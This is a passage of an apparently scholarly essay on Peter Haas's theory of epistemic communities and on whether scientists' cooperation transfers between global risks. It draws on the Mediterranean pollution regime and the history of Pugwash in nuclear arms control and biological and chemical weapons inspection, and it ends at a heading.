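# Epistemic communities of scientists and cooperation across global risks

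## What an epistemic community is and how it could carry cooperation between fields

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share an understanding of how a problem works and what governments should do about it. Political scientists use the idea to explain why states with sharply different interests have sometimes agreed on common policies, for instance on marine pollution, nuclear arms or whaling, after specialists reached a shared view and pressed it on officials.

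Mai'a Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, traces the idea of an epistemic community to Ludwik Fleck, who wrote in 1935 of "thought collectives", and to Thomas Kuhn's account of scientists who work within one paradigm. The sociologist Burkart Holzner first used the phrase in 1968, and the political scientist Ernst Haas brought it into the study of international relations. The version most scholars now cite comes from Ernst Haas's son Peter, who wrote the introduction to a 1992 special issue of *International Organization* on the subject. Claire Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, counted 638 works from 54 disciplines that cite that introduction. Few of them use Peter Haas's definition to identify an actual community, and most use the phrase for any group of experts who advise on policy.

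That looseness becomes a problem for anyone studying several global risks at once. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and loss of control over advanced AI each have their own specialists and their own part of government. If a network of scientists helps rival states cooperate on one of these risks, does any of that cooperation carry over to another? Peter Haas did not set out to answer this question, and his theory needs additions before it can, but it does describe fairly exactly what would have to carry over.

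### What sets these experts apart

Peter Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised competence in a particular domain and an "authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" within it. Its members may come from different disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but they must have four things in common. They hold the same principled beliefs, meaning the values that give them a reason to act. They hold the same causal beliefs about what produces the problem and how each possible policy would affect it. They apply the same tests of validity, so they agree on what counts as good evidence even when they disagree about a particular finding. Finally, they pursue a common policy aim.

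*Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* (Olga Löblová, 2018) gives a worked example of an epistemic community. Its members practise health technology assessment, which means they review what a drug or device does and what it costs, to help a health system decide whether to pay for it. They believe that public money should buy only treatments that are effective, or effective for their price (a value). They also believe that decisions based on evidence distribute health resources better (a causal belief), and that one can measure or at least categorise a treatment's benefits and costs (a test of validity). They want governments to adopt such assessments as an answer to growing health budgets (a policy aim).

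Other groups have some of these features and lack others. In a pair of diagrams Haas sorts them roughly like this:

| Group | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | Agreed body of knowledge | Common interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Profession or discipline | no | yes | yes | no |
| Lobby or campaign | yes | no | no | yes |
| Legislature or government agency | no | no | no | no |

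Economists as a whole share models and methods but no single set of aims, which makes them a profession rather than an epistemic community. Keynesian economists also share a preferred set of policies, so they could form an epistemic community. Lobbies, campaigns and other interest groups have shared aims too, but Haas argues that they would stay in the policy debate if new findings undercut their causal beliefs, whereas members of an epistemic community would withdraw. His example is the international management of whaling, where M. J. Peterson distinguished cetologists (scientists who study whales) from the managers of the whaling industry and from the environmentalists who lobbied on the issue.

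The retreat test is demanding. It is also hard to apply, because experts seldom meet a refutation clear enough for an outsider to see who backs down. Researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether members revised their published estimates when the data weakened the case for their cause.

The experts in an epistemic community can be wrong. Haas writes about accepted beliefs, which may or may not be correct, and he studies a network's influence rather than the quality of its advice. He notes that people who sincerely expect their shared understanding to serve the collective good can still cause serious harm, and cites work on the military doctrines that preceded the First World War.

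### From uncertainty to institutions

The causal account begins with officials who do not know what to do, because the success of their choices depends heavily on what other states choose and nobody can fully estimate the consequences. They need someone to explain how a physical or social process works and where a given action is likely to lead. Raw data or a guess at a rival's intentions would not help them much. Haas adds that officials often fail to notice how little they understand until a crisis disrupts their habits, and that experts sometimes cause this disruption themselves when an alarming result reaches the news.

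Leaders may also consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have somebody to blame if it fails. Haas accepts this but argues that experts consulted for these reasons may still move policy toward goals the leaders never had in mind.

The experts then frame the problem by setting out its causes and effects, showing how it affects other problems, and working out which policies might help. This can change what a government sees as its own interest. A minister who accepts a dirty bay for the sake of growth may think differently once a marine biologist has shown how much the pollution costs the fishing fleet and the hotels. Politicians still make the decision, but experts narrow the choice by explaining which options would not work.

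The theory gives much weight to official posts because advice from outside is easy to ignore. Members of the network take jobs in regulatory agencies, advisory bodies, ministries and the secretariats of international organisations, and their view of the problem enters the routine work of government. That view can then spread from one state to another, either because the network has members in several countries or because officials it has persuaded then persuade their foreign counterparts. Emanuel Adler's study of nuclear arms control, in the same special issue, follows a network that began in a single country.

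In the last step, institutions such as treaty bodies and ministries adopt the experts' account of a problem. Cooperation can then continue even after the balance of power that first made it possible has changed. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, conclude that the influence of these networks persists mainly through the institutions they help to create. If so, this matters for cooperation between fields, because whatever those institutions cannot or will not take up is likely to fade as the networks' original members retire.

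### The Mediterranean

Peter Haas had worked out much of this by studying one case, the pollution of the Mediterranean. In the mid-1970s the states around the sea, some of them enemies, agreed on the Mediterranean Action Plan, a joint programme sponsored by the UN Environment Programme. A convention followed in 1976, with rules on dumping from ships and on emergencies such as oil spills. A protocol in 1980 addressed the harder problem of pollution from land, which came from rivers, factories and sewers.

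The governments started with different views. Algeria and Egypt at first thought pollution control would slow industrial growth, which the richer northern states could better afford. Both later supported the plan. In *Do regimes matter?* (1989), Haas attributes such shifts to the power the agreement gave a group of experts, made up of ecologically minded scientists and officials, who could then turn their governments toward new objectives. National policies converged because these experts were doing the same in other capitals and acted together across borders.

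Here an early and fairly modest agreement came first. The network of experts gained standing through it and used that standing to get more done, which strengthened the institution in turn. On the simplest reading of the theory, by contrast, experts reach a consensus before governments sign a treaty.

Haas's case for crediting the experts, rather than worried hotel owners or pressure from France, rests on timing and on comparison between countries. Support for the plan grew in countries where members of the network had gained authority, and it grew after they gained it. Algeria and Egypt still wanted cheap industrial growth, so a fixed national interest cannot easily explain the change.

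Several groups of other natural scientists allied with the ecologists. Haas reports that these groups shared some, but not all, of the ecologists' causal beliefs and policy concerns. Adler and Haas add that the ecologists' programme was rich enough for other groups to gain from supporting it. This starts to look like ordinary coalition politics, and critics have used the resemblance in their arguments.

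The case has two limitations as evidence. First, Dunlop regards it as an extreme case, in which experts could get decision-makers to cooperate in ways they otherwise would not have, and she warns against treating it as the standard for others. Second, convergent policies do not necessarily mean a cleaner sea. Frantzi's *International environmental regime effectiveness* describes the plan's effectiveness as ambiguous and dependent on the viewpoint taken. Haas's claim is about what governments did, which is better supported than the plan's effect on the sea.

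### Why the theory stops at the edge of an issue

Each step in this sequence concerns only the problem at hand. The definition gives experts authority within a domain, and Haas writes that shared aversions help to hold a network together, since members are reluctant to deal with policy agendas outside their common enterprise. A marine ecologist who has won over a cabinet on sewage has no obvious standing on missiles. Haas does cite an argument by the physicist Alvin Weinberg that the influence of scientific specialists often extends beyond the fields in which they trained. Experts could therefore have influence in another field, but it would rest more on prestige than on knowledge.

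One way to extend the theory is to ask when governments treat two issues together, which is called issue linkage. In *Why Collaborate?* (1980), Ernst Haas argued that changes in knowledge and objectives together lead states to redefine what the "issue" is, and so to link matters they had kept apart. He distinguished kinds of linkage by what connects the issues.

In tactical linkage, governments connect issues only to gain an advantage. For example, a state says it will sign a fisheries agreement if it gets a concession on tariffs. The two issues have no intellectual connection, and the link lasts as long as the bargain. In fragmented linkage, a coalition shares a broad goal, such as a fairer world economy, and ties issues together to keep its members on board, while they remain unsure how the issues affect one another. Substantive linkage is based on knowledge. Governments on different sides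 accept that two problems are causally connected and conclude that they cannot deal well with one while ignoring the other.

Haas used money, the oceans and technology transfer as examples. He called the long negotiations on the law of the sea a case of "premature" packaging because, he argued, weak states had bundled together concerns whose only common feature was that they lay on or under the water. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a blog post, quotes the passage and calls it flatly wrong. The disagreement shows that informed people can differ on whether a link between issues is substantive. Consensual knowledge, meaning beliefs about cause and effect that experts and governments on different sides accept at a given time, therefore has to cover the link as well as each issue on its own.

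Peter Haas's theory already allows for one way that cooperation could spread between fields. Experts on one problem discover that it bears on another, and governments then extend their cooperation to the second problem. Haas expects experts, among other things, to show officials how issues interlock, and he quotes his father's remark that new scientific knowledge can create agreement on causal links that nobody had recognised before. When officials come to share the scientists' broader understanding, they may want broader cooperation too.

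Yet much of what people mean by cooperation spreading needs no causal link. A physicist who has learned to run a quiet, useful meeting with foreign weapons designers can apply that skill to work on pathogens, whether or not missiles and pathogens are related. Leonard Seabrooke, a scholar of international political economy, describes something similar, which he calls epistemic arbitrage. His professionals move between bodies of knowledge and benefit from bringing to one group what is routine in another, and the successful ones come to influence which knowledge counts. They act strategically, for position as much as for principle, which makes them less noble than Haas's experts but perhaps more likely to enter a new field.

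### People, methods and institutions as carriers

Haas wrote that ideas "would be sterile without carriers", meaning the experts who take ideas from society into government and from one country to another. Describing movement between fields requires a broader definition, in which a carrier is a person, a method or an institution that moves from cooperation on one risk to cooperation on another. Each can move without the others.

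People who move between fields bring acquaintance with the other side, a reputation for discretion and a sense of what can be said in which setting. These are hard to write down, so they tend to move only when the people do. Their authority may not move with them, because specialists in the new field may see them as amateurs and officials may not know whom to believe. People also change fields for reasons that have little to do with cooperation, such as the end of a grant, so a familiar name on a new list of participants is weaker evidence that cooperation has carried over than it seems.

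Methods can spread between fields by imitation, even if no people move between them. A field might copy a way of organising a scientific assessment, a technique for verifying compliance, a type of computer model or a format for unofficial talks. But the method may not suit its new field. Cross collects conditions for expert influence from earlier studies, including respected quantitative data and a problem that lies in natural systems rather than social ones. A method that succeeded because both conditions held may work less well where neither does, even if its new users copy it faithfully.

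Institutions such as academies, UN bodies and ministries can take on a second problem with the staff, rules and habits they acquired on the first. This reuse is not always learning. In an example Haas takes from the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen, Norway's oil ministry had to regulate offshore rigs in the 1970s and applied its safety regulations for oil tankers, because those were the rules it had. *Learning to Learn*, by Peter and Ernst Haas, instead models how epistemic communities contribute to learning inside organisations, and tries to specify which organisational features help to turn a shared vision into broad patterns of action. If they are right that such features matter, two organisations with equally good advisers may differ a great deal in what they can carry over from one problem to the next.

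A carrier, such as a model, may move to a new field even when cooperation does not. Two rival states may have used the model together in the old field, but only one of them may have it in the new one.

### Bargaining and power

James Sebenius, a scholar of negotiation, objected to the theory in the same issue that launched it. In Dunlop's summary, he argues that experts who share a belief are at best a "natural coalition", and that policy changes when they turn it into a "winning coalition" by bargaining with others. On this view, the Mediterranean ecologists prevailed because they offered enough people enough of what those people wanted. Ronald Krebs, whose criticism Cross reports, goes further, arguing that experts may guide governments on the details of pollution or military deployments, but that this hardly describes how leaders form their views on the basic questions of international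 politics.

Haas concedes that how far state behaviour reflects experts' preferences depends strongly on the distribution of power between states. One of his own contributors, John Ikenberry, studied the British and American economists behind the post-war monetary settlement and found that experts could agree only in areas removed from day-to-day politics. Consensus does not guarantee cooperation either. Efforts to cooperate through international commodity agreements collapsed after new knowledge led to the conclusion that cooperation would bring no joint gains. Dunlop found that experts in Europe and the United States interpreted the same studies of growth hormones in contrasting ways, and that their governments used those studies to justify opposing rules.

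Cross replies to Krebs that many epistemic communities sit inside government and so have little trouble getting access. This answers only half of the objection, because an expert inside a ministry can reach the minister but may also owe the post to holding convenient views. There is a better answer to Sebenius, whose account still needs the experts, because without people who believe the same thing for the same reasons there is no natural coalition to enlarge. But he does change the burden of proof, since showing that knowledge produced cooperation now requires checking whether the reluctant states were persuaded or paid.

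### The missing failures

The early literature on epistemic communities consists largely of cases in which experts got at least some of what they wanted, so readers cannot tell how often an equally able network got nothing. Löblová has done the most to correct this. In her account, experts who have formed a community must spread their views, reach decision-makers (or become decision-makers), and convince them.

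In Poland, specialists in health technology assessment did all three. They ran workshops and training for officials of the health ministry and of the body that pays for care. Key members gained influence in the ministry, then persuaded the minister that assessment would solve two urgent problems: complying with a European directive and defining a basic package of health services. In the Czech Republic, a community actively pursued the same goal, but the country did not set up an assessment system. At the EU level, repeated attempts over many years to create a dedicated body had brought limited results by the time she wrote.

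Several explanations could fit such failures. The experts may never have persuaded the people whose consent they needed. Rivals, such as a competing group of experts, may have defeated them. Jeremy Youde has described one such group, a "counter-epistemic community" in South Africa with a radically different account of AIDS and what to do about it. Löblová adds lack of demand to the older explanations. Policymakers listen to experts when they want advice, whether to solve a pressing problem, to gain legitimacy or to support a position they already hold. Without that demand, clearer briefings will not help. She leaves open which explanation best fits the European case.

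The bias is probably worse for transfer between fields. A network that failed to influence its own government at least leaves reports and memoirs, but there is no record to study when a network could have carried cooperation into a second field and never tried.

Cross looks inside epistemic communities for what makes some strong and others weak. She argues that they vary in cohesion, rather than simply existing or not, and hypothesizes that the more cohesive ones have more influence. She proposes to judge cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, whether they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture. Informal meetings in small groups matter a good deal. She reports that when senior European Union military officials receive firm instructions from their capitals that would break an existing consensus, they often stay away from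 the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out.

The anecdote suggests that loyalty to a group of colleagues can compete with loyalty to a government, but it does not establish that cohesion causes influence. Influence may instead produce cohesion, because a group that governments already listen to will find it easier to meet often and recruit well. Cross presents the link as a proposition for comparative research to test. High rank and expertise are not enough to make a group an epistemic community. In *The Limits of Epistemic Communities*, Cross concludes that the high-level security experts at two EU bodies, the European Defence Agency and the Intelligence Analysis Centre, do not form one.

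Cohesion may also have a drawback that she does not discuss. The traits that bind a network, such as long shared training and its own culture, could make its members slower to move to another field and less welcome there. A loose network with many part-time members might have less influence on the first issue it works on but do more to carry cooperation to the next.

### Science and policy shape each other

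Scholars in science and technology studies, the social study of how research is made, doubt that experts produce knowledge in one stage and deliver it in another, as the argument so far has assumed. In 2002, the Swedish sociologists Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist argued that policy needs had helped shape the science in the European regime on long-range air pollution by influencing what researchers measured and which results governments could use. In their account, scientific consensus and political agreement therefore developed together. If they are right, one cannot treat the consensus as an independent cause of the agreement.

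Some evidence supports their view. Dunlop cites a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and EU member states, in which scientists' policy preferences varied with both their left–right political values and their national context. She also distinguishes networks that formed on their own among researchers from those that governments assembled for a purpose, such as the Delors Committee, whose members worked out how to achieve a European monetary union that political leaders already wanted.

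Haas had anticipated some of this, and he takes a middle position that he calls limited constructivism. He holds that the world exists independently of those who study it and that the categories they use are social products, but that they can still reach consensus about its nature in the long run. In his view, social conditioning affects some disciplines more than others, and informed study can detect it. His examples of experts who resisted pressure are corporate atmospheric scientists who stood by their findings on the ozone layer against their company's immediate interests, and C. Everett Koop, a US surgeon general who personally opposed abortion but would not publicly oppose it on medical grounds.

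These examples show that individuals can be honest under pressure, but they do not address the subtler claim that politics influences which questions get asked and funded. The two camps have seldom debated this claim. Johan Christensen describes research on expertise in policymaking as a set of "parallel monologues", with researchers in political science, sociology and science studies engaging with each other only casually. The critics' point is still useful for studying transfer between fields. If policy and science shape each other within a field, then a method that moves to another field brings some of the old politics with it, including assumptions about who takes part and what they may discuss.

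### Three questions for every case

Scientists have tried to build cooperation on global risks in settings ranging from the Cold War Pugwash conferences to current talks between Chinese and Western researchers on advanced AI. The same three questions can be asked about each case.

To judge whether the experts formed an epistemic community, researchers can examine what members wrote and said before they had influence, their testimony to legislatures, and the names that recur on delegation lists. Haas suggests comparing the key variables and equations in their models, since people who share causal beliefs tend to model a problem alike. All four elements of an epistemic community must be present, and on both sides if the states are rivals. Regular meetings are not enough, since two delegations may meet every year for decades without agreeing on anything of substance. Cross's measures help to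 distinguish a strong network from a weak one. Signs that members changed their advice when the evidence changed would count heavily in favour of an epistemic community, while signs that they were reading out instructions would count against it.

To judge whether the experts changed policy, one has to trace their advice to a named decision and then ask what the government would otherwise have done. Haas recommends comparing countries with and without an active network, and the periods before and after its activity. Rival explanations need equally careful testing. Records of side payments, threats or a sudden shift in the balance of power would support Sebenius's explanation, while a decision that predates the advice would suggest that officials wanted the advice to justify it. It also helps to separate means from ends, as Dunlop does, because a government may accept the experts' technical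 account but keep its own objectives.

If something did cross from one field into another, showing it requires identifying the person, method or institution that carried it. There should be evidence that this carrier played a part in work on the earlier risk and then on the later one, and some trace of the transfer, such as a founding document that cites the older model or an organiser who recalls borrowing it. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, since two fields may look alike because the same foundation funded both or because both responded to the same crisis. It also matters whether the later cooperation would have happened without the carrier. Where governments came to treat the two risks together, the record of their negotiations should show whether they had accepted a causal connection or struck a bargain. Even if a carrier did arrive, whether rival states then cooperated more on the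 second risk than they had before is a separate question.

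## Pugwash: from nuclear arms control to biological and chemical weapons

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private meetings at which scientists from rival states have discussed weapons and war since 1957. Their main subject during the Cold War was nuclear arms control, but from 1959 they also took up biological and chemical weapons. This makes them a rare case of one network entering a second field.

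The Pugwash conferences are named after a fishing village in Nova Scotia, where 22 people from ten countries, 15 of them physicists, met in July 1957. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. It was a response to a manifesto signed two years earlier by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others, which urged scientists to meet to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, trace much of the alarm to an American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954. Fallout from the test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them, and scientists began to challenge official claims that fallout did little harm.

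### Private guests and official listeners

A small Continuing Committee ran the organisation and decided whom to invite. Participants came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves" in the words of Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who was secretary general until 1973. They could not attribute remarks to their speakers outside the room. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe how carefully the committee planned informal contact, with banquets, concerts, walks and side rooms for unplanned talks. Attendance had grown to 175 by the 1962 London conference. The Dubrovnik conference a year later had 64 participants, including 13 Americans, 11 Soviet citizens and 7 Britons (Pugwash, 1963).

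Soviet participants attended as individuals only in a limited sense. The state chose people it considered politically reliable, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. China and Czechoslovakia did much the same. Two Soviet members of the Continuing Committee, Aleksandr Topchiev and Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, had direct links to the Kremlin. Vladimir Pavlichenko, an official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, came to the first meeting as an interpreter and attended all of the first 15. According to Perry Robinson's *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (1998), participants generally assumed that he was a KGB officer, and he did nothing to correct them. The Western organisers knew about these ties to the state and tolerated them because participants who reported to Moscow gave them a way to reach the Soviet government.

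Western governments distrusted their own participants at first. Critics in the United States called Pugwash a communist front, and the organisers stopped taking Eaton's money once his friendliness towards the Soviet Union became embarrassing. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) note in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that in the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of an official advisory board to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. At other times American delegates kept in close touch with the White House, partly so that their foreign counterparts would take them seriously.

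Ideas from the conferences reached governments on paper and by word of mouth. The committee sent proceedings and a quarterly newsletter to participants, heads of state and interested institutions, about 850 copies in all. It also published a statement after each conference, but at Stowe, Vermont, in September 1961, just after the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing, Henry Kissinger and several other Americans would not endorse the text. Perry Robinson suggests this may have been the point after which Pugwash relied less on public declarations and more on small expert groups. Word of mouth probably mattered more than paper. Soviet delegates routinely reported home, and from about 1960 Washington and London increasingly sent people who advised ministers or soon would, such as Jerome Wiesner and Solly Zuckerman. Such conversations leave few records, which is the main difficulty in judging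 what Pugwash achieved.

### Sealed boxes and the test ban

One proposal did leave a record. By 1962 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had spent about four years negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and they were stuck on underground tests. Seismographs detect both underground explosions and earthquakes, and seismologists at the time could not always tell them apart. Western governments therefore wanted to send inspectors to the site of any suspicious event. According to Time's chronology of the talks, the United States suggested 20 inspections and the Soviet Union countered with three in August 1960. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

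Three American and three Soviet scientists who attended the 1962 Pugwash conference suggested a partial solution. The host country would accept unmanned seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", in its earthquake zones. The Federation of American Scientists explained in March 1963 that each station would hold sealed recording equipment, and that either an international body or the other side would help run it and collect the data. The seals would make it harder for the host to tamper with the record, and the host would not have to accept resident foreign staff.

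A station close to an event can record signals that distant stations miss, which helps seismologists identify earthquakes. With fewer unexplained events, inspectors would have fewer sites to visit. But some events would remain ambiguous no matter how many stations were installed, and only a visit could establish what they were.

Governments took up the idea within weeks, and their responses focused on this weakness. In November, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the British Parliament that the boxes might reduce the number of unidentified events in the Soviet Union but would not remove the need for verification (Hansard, 1962). The Soviet government then proposed placing three boxes on its own territory, with access for international personnel. A British minister replied in a written answer on 19 December that the stations could help with detection if correctly sited, but that some on-site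 inspection would still be necessary (Hansard, 1962).

Agreement briefly looked possible. In January 1963 Moscow again accepted three inspections a year, and The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reports that the United States lowered its demand from between 10 and 12 to seven. Neither side would move further. That summer the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests, which the boxes were meant to detect, remained legal.

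The best-documented Pugwash proposal of the period concerned the part of the test ban that governments failed to agree on. It influenced the negotiations, since a prime minister discussed it by name and the Soviet Union adopted it as an official position. Whether the scientists persuaded the Soviet government is less certain. The three Soviet scientists who co-wrote the proposal had come with their state's approval, and Moscow may already have liked the idea and used them to propose it unofficially. In that case, Pugwash gave a willing government a useful channel but didn't change its mind.

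### Missile defence

The argument against missile defence took longer to spread. It starts from deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could still retaliate. Suppose a government believes it can deter a surprise attack only if 100 of its warheads could reach their targets in retaliation. If its rival has no missile defence, 100 warheads must survive the attack. If the rival's defences can stop half of them, 200 must survive, and if they can stop four-fifths, 500 must survive. In general, *N*/(1 − *p*) warheads must survive, where *N* is the number that must reach their targets and *p* is the share that the defences stop.

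Nobody can measure *p* before a war, so a cautious government assumes a high figure and builds up its arsenal to match. Its rival sees only the growing arsenal and wants more missiles and defences of its own. Defences also work better against the weakened retaliation of a country that has just been hit than against a full first strike, so building them can look like preparation for a first strike. On this reasoning, two hostile states may both be safer if neither can protect its cities.

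Two Americans, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, set out the case for limiting missile defences in a paper for the Pugwash conference at Udaipur, India, in early 1964. Many Soviet participants found it perverse. Evangelista and colleagues note that even the Soviet members of Pugwash did not at first accept the logic of mutual assured destruction, and that their American counterparts worked hard to persuade them. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the argument to the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it. He thought the two countries should limit weapons that killed people rather than those that protected them. Yet in May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted each country to two defended sites with at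 most 100 interceptors per site.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, attributes the change in Moscow between 1967 and 1972 to the spread of an idea. American experts worked out the theory of arms control, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the Soviet Union and into the treaty. Kraft and Sachse recall that Adler called Pugwash a kind of "switchboard", through which people made and kept connections. In this account, the epistemic community was American, and Pugwash helped spread its ideas.

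Adler also concedes that this community was a collection of factions with some common ground against shared rivals, and he uses the case to ask how much coherence an epistemic community needs. Peter Haas's definition requires shared causal beliefs. At the 1964 conference, the Americans and most of their Soviet colleagues held opposite causal beliefs about missile defence, so by that definition they did not yet form an epistemic community across the blocs.

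The political scientist Matthew Evangelista studied the Soviet side, using the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. He describes a "paradox of state strength" in which Soviet scientists had less freedom than Western ones to criticise their government, but the well-placed among them could reach its leaders more easily because few people held power. He argues that contacts across the blocs depended on domestic political conditions, such as the thaw that followed Stalin's death in 1953.

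The delay fits Evangelista's account better than Adler's. Well-connected Soviet delegates heard the argument in 1964, and the premier still dismissed it three years later, so exposure to the idea was not enough. But the eventual change has a simpler explanation. In September 1967 the United States announced that it would build its own missile defence, which gave Soviet leaders a practical reason to want limits whatever they thought of the theory. A convincing case for the scientists' influence would need internal Soviet papers, written before the policy changed, that use their argument and identify its source.

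Evangelista found one surviving document particularly valuable, a 1972 draft report in which Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, sought to justify continued state support for the group. The report shows what Millionshchikov thought officials would value, but it is weaker evidence of what Pugwash had done, since he had good reason to overstate its achievements.

### Did Pugwash achieve the treaties?

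In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an essay on dialogue about artificial intelligence, Gardels writes that Pugwash was influential in achieving the partial test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and that it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 for these efforts. Many people who propose new dialogues repeat some version of this list. The Nobel committee's short citation is more careful, honouring "efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics" without naming any treaty.

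The historians who have done the most archival research are even more cautious. Kraft and colleagues judge that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy and "may have" influenced policy directly. The studies that Kraft and Sachse collected show that national delegations were bound by their governments, and the editors write that posturing along national lines was a constant feature of the meetings. The available record is incomplete because organisers preferred to handle sensitive business in person or by telephone, and many nuclear records remain classified.

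Participants had fewer doubts about Pugwash's influence. In its newsletter, Pugwash (1964) saw "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a proposal that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, made at the United Nations in 1962. The superpowers would keep a minimal nuclear deterrent as a stage on the way to disarmament. Pugwash also pointed to the close match between its topics and those of the official talks in Geneva. But the same people often followed both, and the topics would also match if the official talks had set Pugwash's agenda.

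The evidence that Pugwash influenced the nuclear treaties on the list varies from treaty to treaty. For the test ban, a documented proposal addressed the part the treaty left out. For the ABM Treaty, American scientists took an argument to their Soviet colleagues years before the governments agreed, though there are rival explanations for the final step. The evidence is weakest for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kraft and Sachse cite the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, who regards the conferences as a source of ideas that shaped policy on the test ban and non-proliferation, but this judgement is too general to show which idea mattered, who carried it, or which official adopted it.

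Pugwash could have influenced the Kremlin despite state control of the Soviet delegation, because delegates the Kremlin had chosen and trusted could bring arguments back to it. But that control restricted who could speak. The dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to Pugwash in 1975 and 1982 from outside the approved delegation. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a conference paper, reports that his second letter never reached the anniversary meeting for which he had written it. The paper interprets both letters as criticism of Soviet science diplomacy and of the limits of Pugwash's dialogue.

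Kraft and Sachse propose putting less weight on influence, narrowly defined, and suggest that Pugwash's long life is itself a measure of its usefulness. That seems too generous, because an organisation can also last because governments find it harmless or useful for gathering intelligence. The two editors classify Pugwash, with reservations, as partly an epistemic community in Mai'a Cross's looser sense. Its nuclear work in the 1960s is better described as a Track II dialogue, meaning regular talks between non-officials of rival states.

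### Biologists among the physicists

Pugwash's work on biological and chemical weapons grew out of its nuclear conferences. Several speakers raised these weapons at the third conference, in Austria in 1958, and the committee devoted the fifth, in August 1959, to them. Most of what follows comes from Julian Perry Robinson, a British chemist who took part in the work from 1968 and relied on published records where he could. He warns that his conclusions are tentative, and he was writing about his own colleagues, so his claims about Pugwash's influence need more checking than his dates.

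Only eight of the 26 participants in 1959 had been at the Austrian meeting. They included Pavlichenko, as well as Rotblat and two other members of the Continuing Committee, who brought the organisation's habits with them. Most of the specialists came from outside this group. Martin Kaplan, a microbiologist at the World Health Organization (WHO), helped plan the conference and led the work for decades. Brock Chisholm, a former head of the WHO, had been involved in Allied preparations for biological warfare during the Second World War.

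The meeting was the first in the Cold War at which scientists from both blocs with relevant expertise discussed these weapons. The Soviet chemist Mikhail Dubinin told participants that about two milligrams of certain nerve agents on the skin could kill a person. In the West, even the chemical identity of these agents was secret, and the US Army did not publish its own estimates for roughly another 20 years. The participants agreed on a statement calling for an end to official secrecy in the relevant sciences and for an impartial body to investigate claims that a state had used such weapons. They also concluded that inspecting for biological and chemical weapons looked "incomparably more difficult" than controlling nuclear ones.

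Three years later, a working group at the Pugwash conference in Cambridge reached the opposite conclusion, agreeing that the procedures envisaged for eliminating nuclear weapons would also be adequate for biological and chemical ones. Perry Robinson finds this astonishing. He thought physicists had a mechanistic outlook that suited deals between two superpowers but made it hard for them to grasp the disorder of the living world. Biological weapons could be within reach of many more states, so a deal between the superpowers would not contain them.

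This was one reason Pugwash set up a separate study group on biological warfare in 1964. The group was meant partly to give biologists a forum that physicists did not dominate. It could use Pugwash's name, invitations and confidentiality rules without adopting its usual way of thinking about arms control.

### Trial inspections and the handover to SIPRI

The group's central idea came from an informal meeting between Kaplan and several biologists on a beach during the Dubrovnik conference of 1963. One of the biologists was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who had spent that summer at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Meselson had just visited the Armaments Control Agency of the Western European Union, a defence alliance. The agency sent small teams to laboratories on the European mainland to examine their production records and research trends. These controls had grown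 out of the terms on which West Germany rearmed in the 1950s. The biologists wondered whether a few Eastern, Western and non-aligned countries might try something similar.

At the Karlovy Vary conference in Czechoslovakia in September 1964, sixteen people planned for the study group to design an inspection scheme and test it in a few central European countries. As far as they could see, governments were doing nothing similar. At a meeting in Stockholm in October 1965, a senior official of the Western European Union's agency advised the group on the questionnaires that laboratories should fill in before a visit. By then, Czechoslovakia, Sweden, Denmark and Austria had shown serious interest.

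Pugwash had little money for research, but Sweden was about to found a peace research institute and had asked Pugwash, among others, for advice. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) opened in July 1966 with a biological weapons project among its first tasks. It took over the trial inspections in different parts of Europe and work on the rapid detection of microbes. Carl-Göran Hedén, a Swedish member of the study group, directed the practical side. Pugwash helped SIPRI find staff and board members, and Perry Robinson describes the work of the two bodies as, for a time, two facets of the same activity. By 1970 so many of the study group's members were working with SIPRI that there seemed little point in convening the group separately.

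The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) brought the Pugwash group's work into official negotiations. The group, which held discussions but had no laboratory, passed a method and its people to SIPRI, which had a budget and good contacts with the Swedish foreign ministry and defence establishment. Sweden in turn proposed the official talks on chemical and biological weapons that began in Geneva in 1968. About 90 people from 19 countries worked on SIPRI's project or advised it, and negotiators received draft chapters of its six-volume study from late 1968.

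### The two conventions

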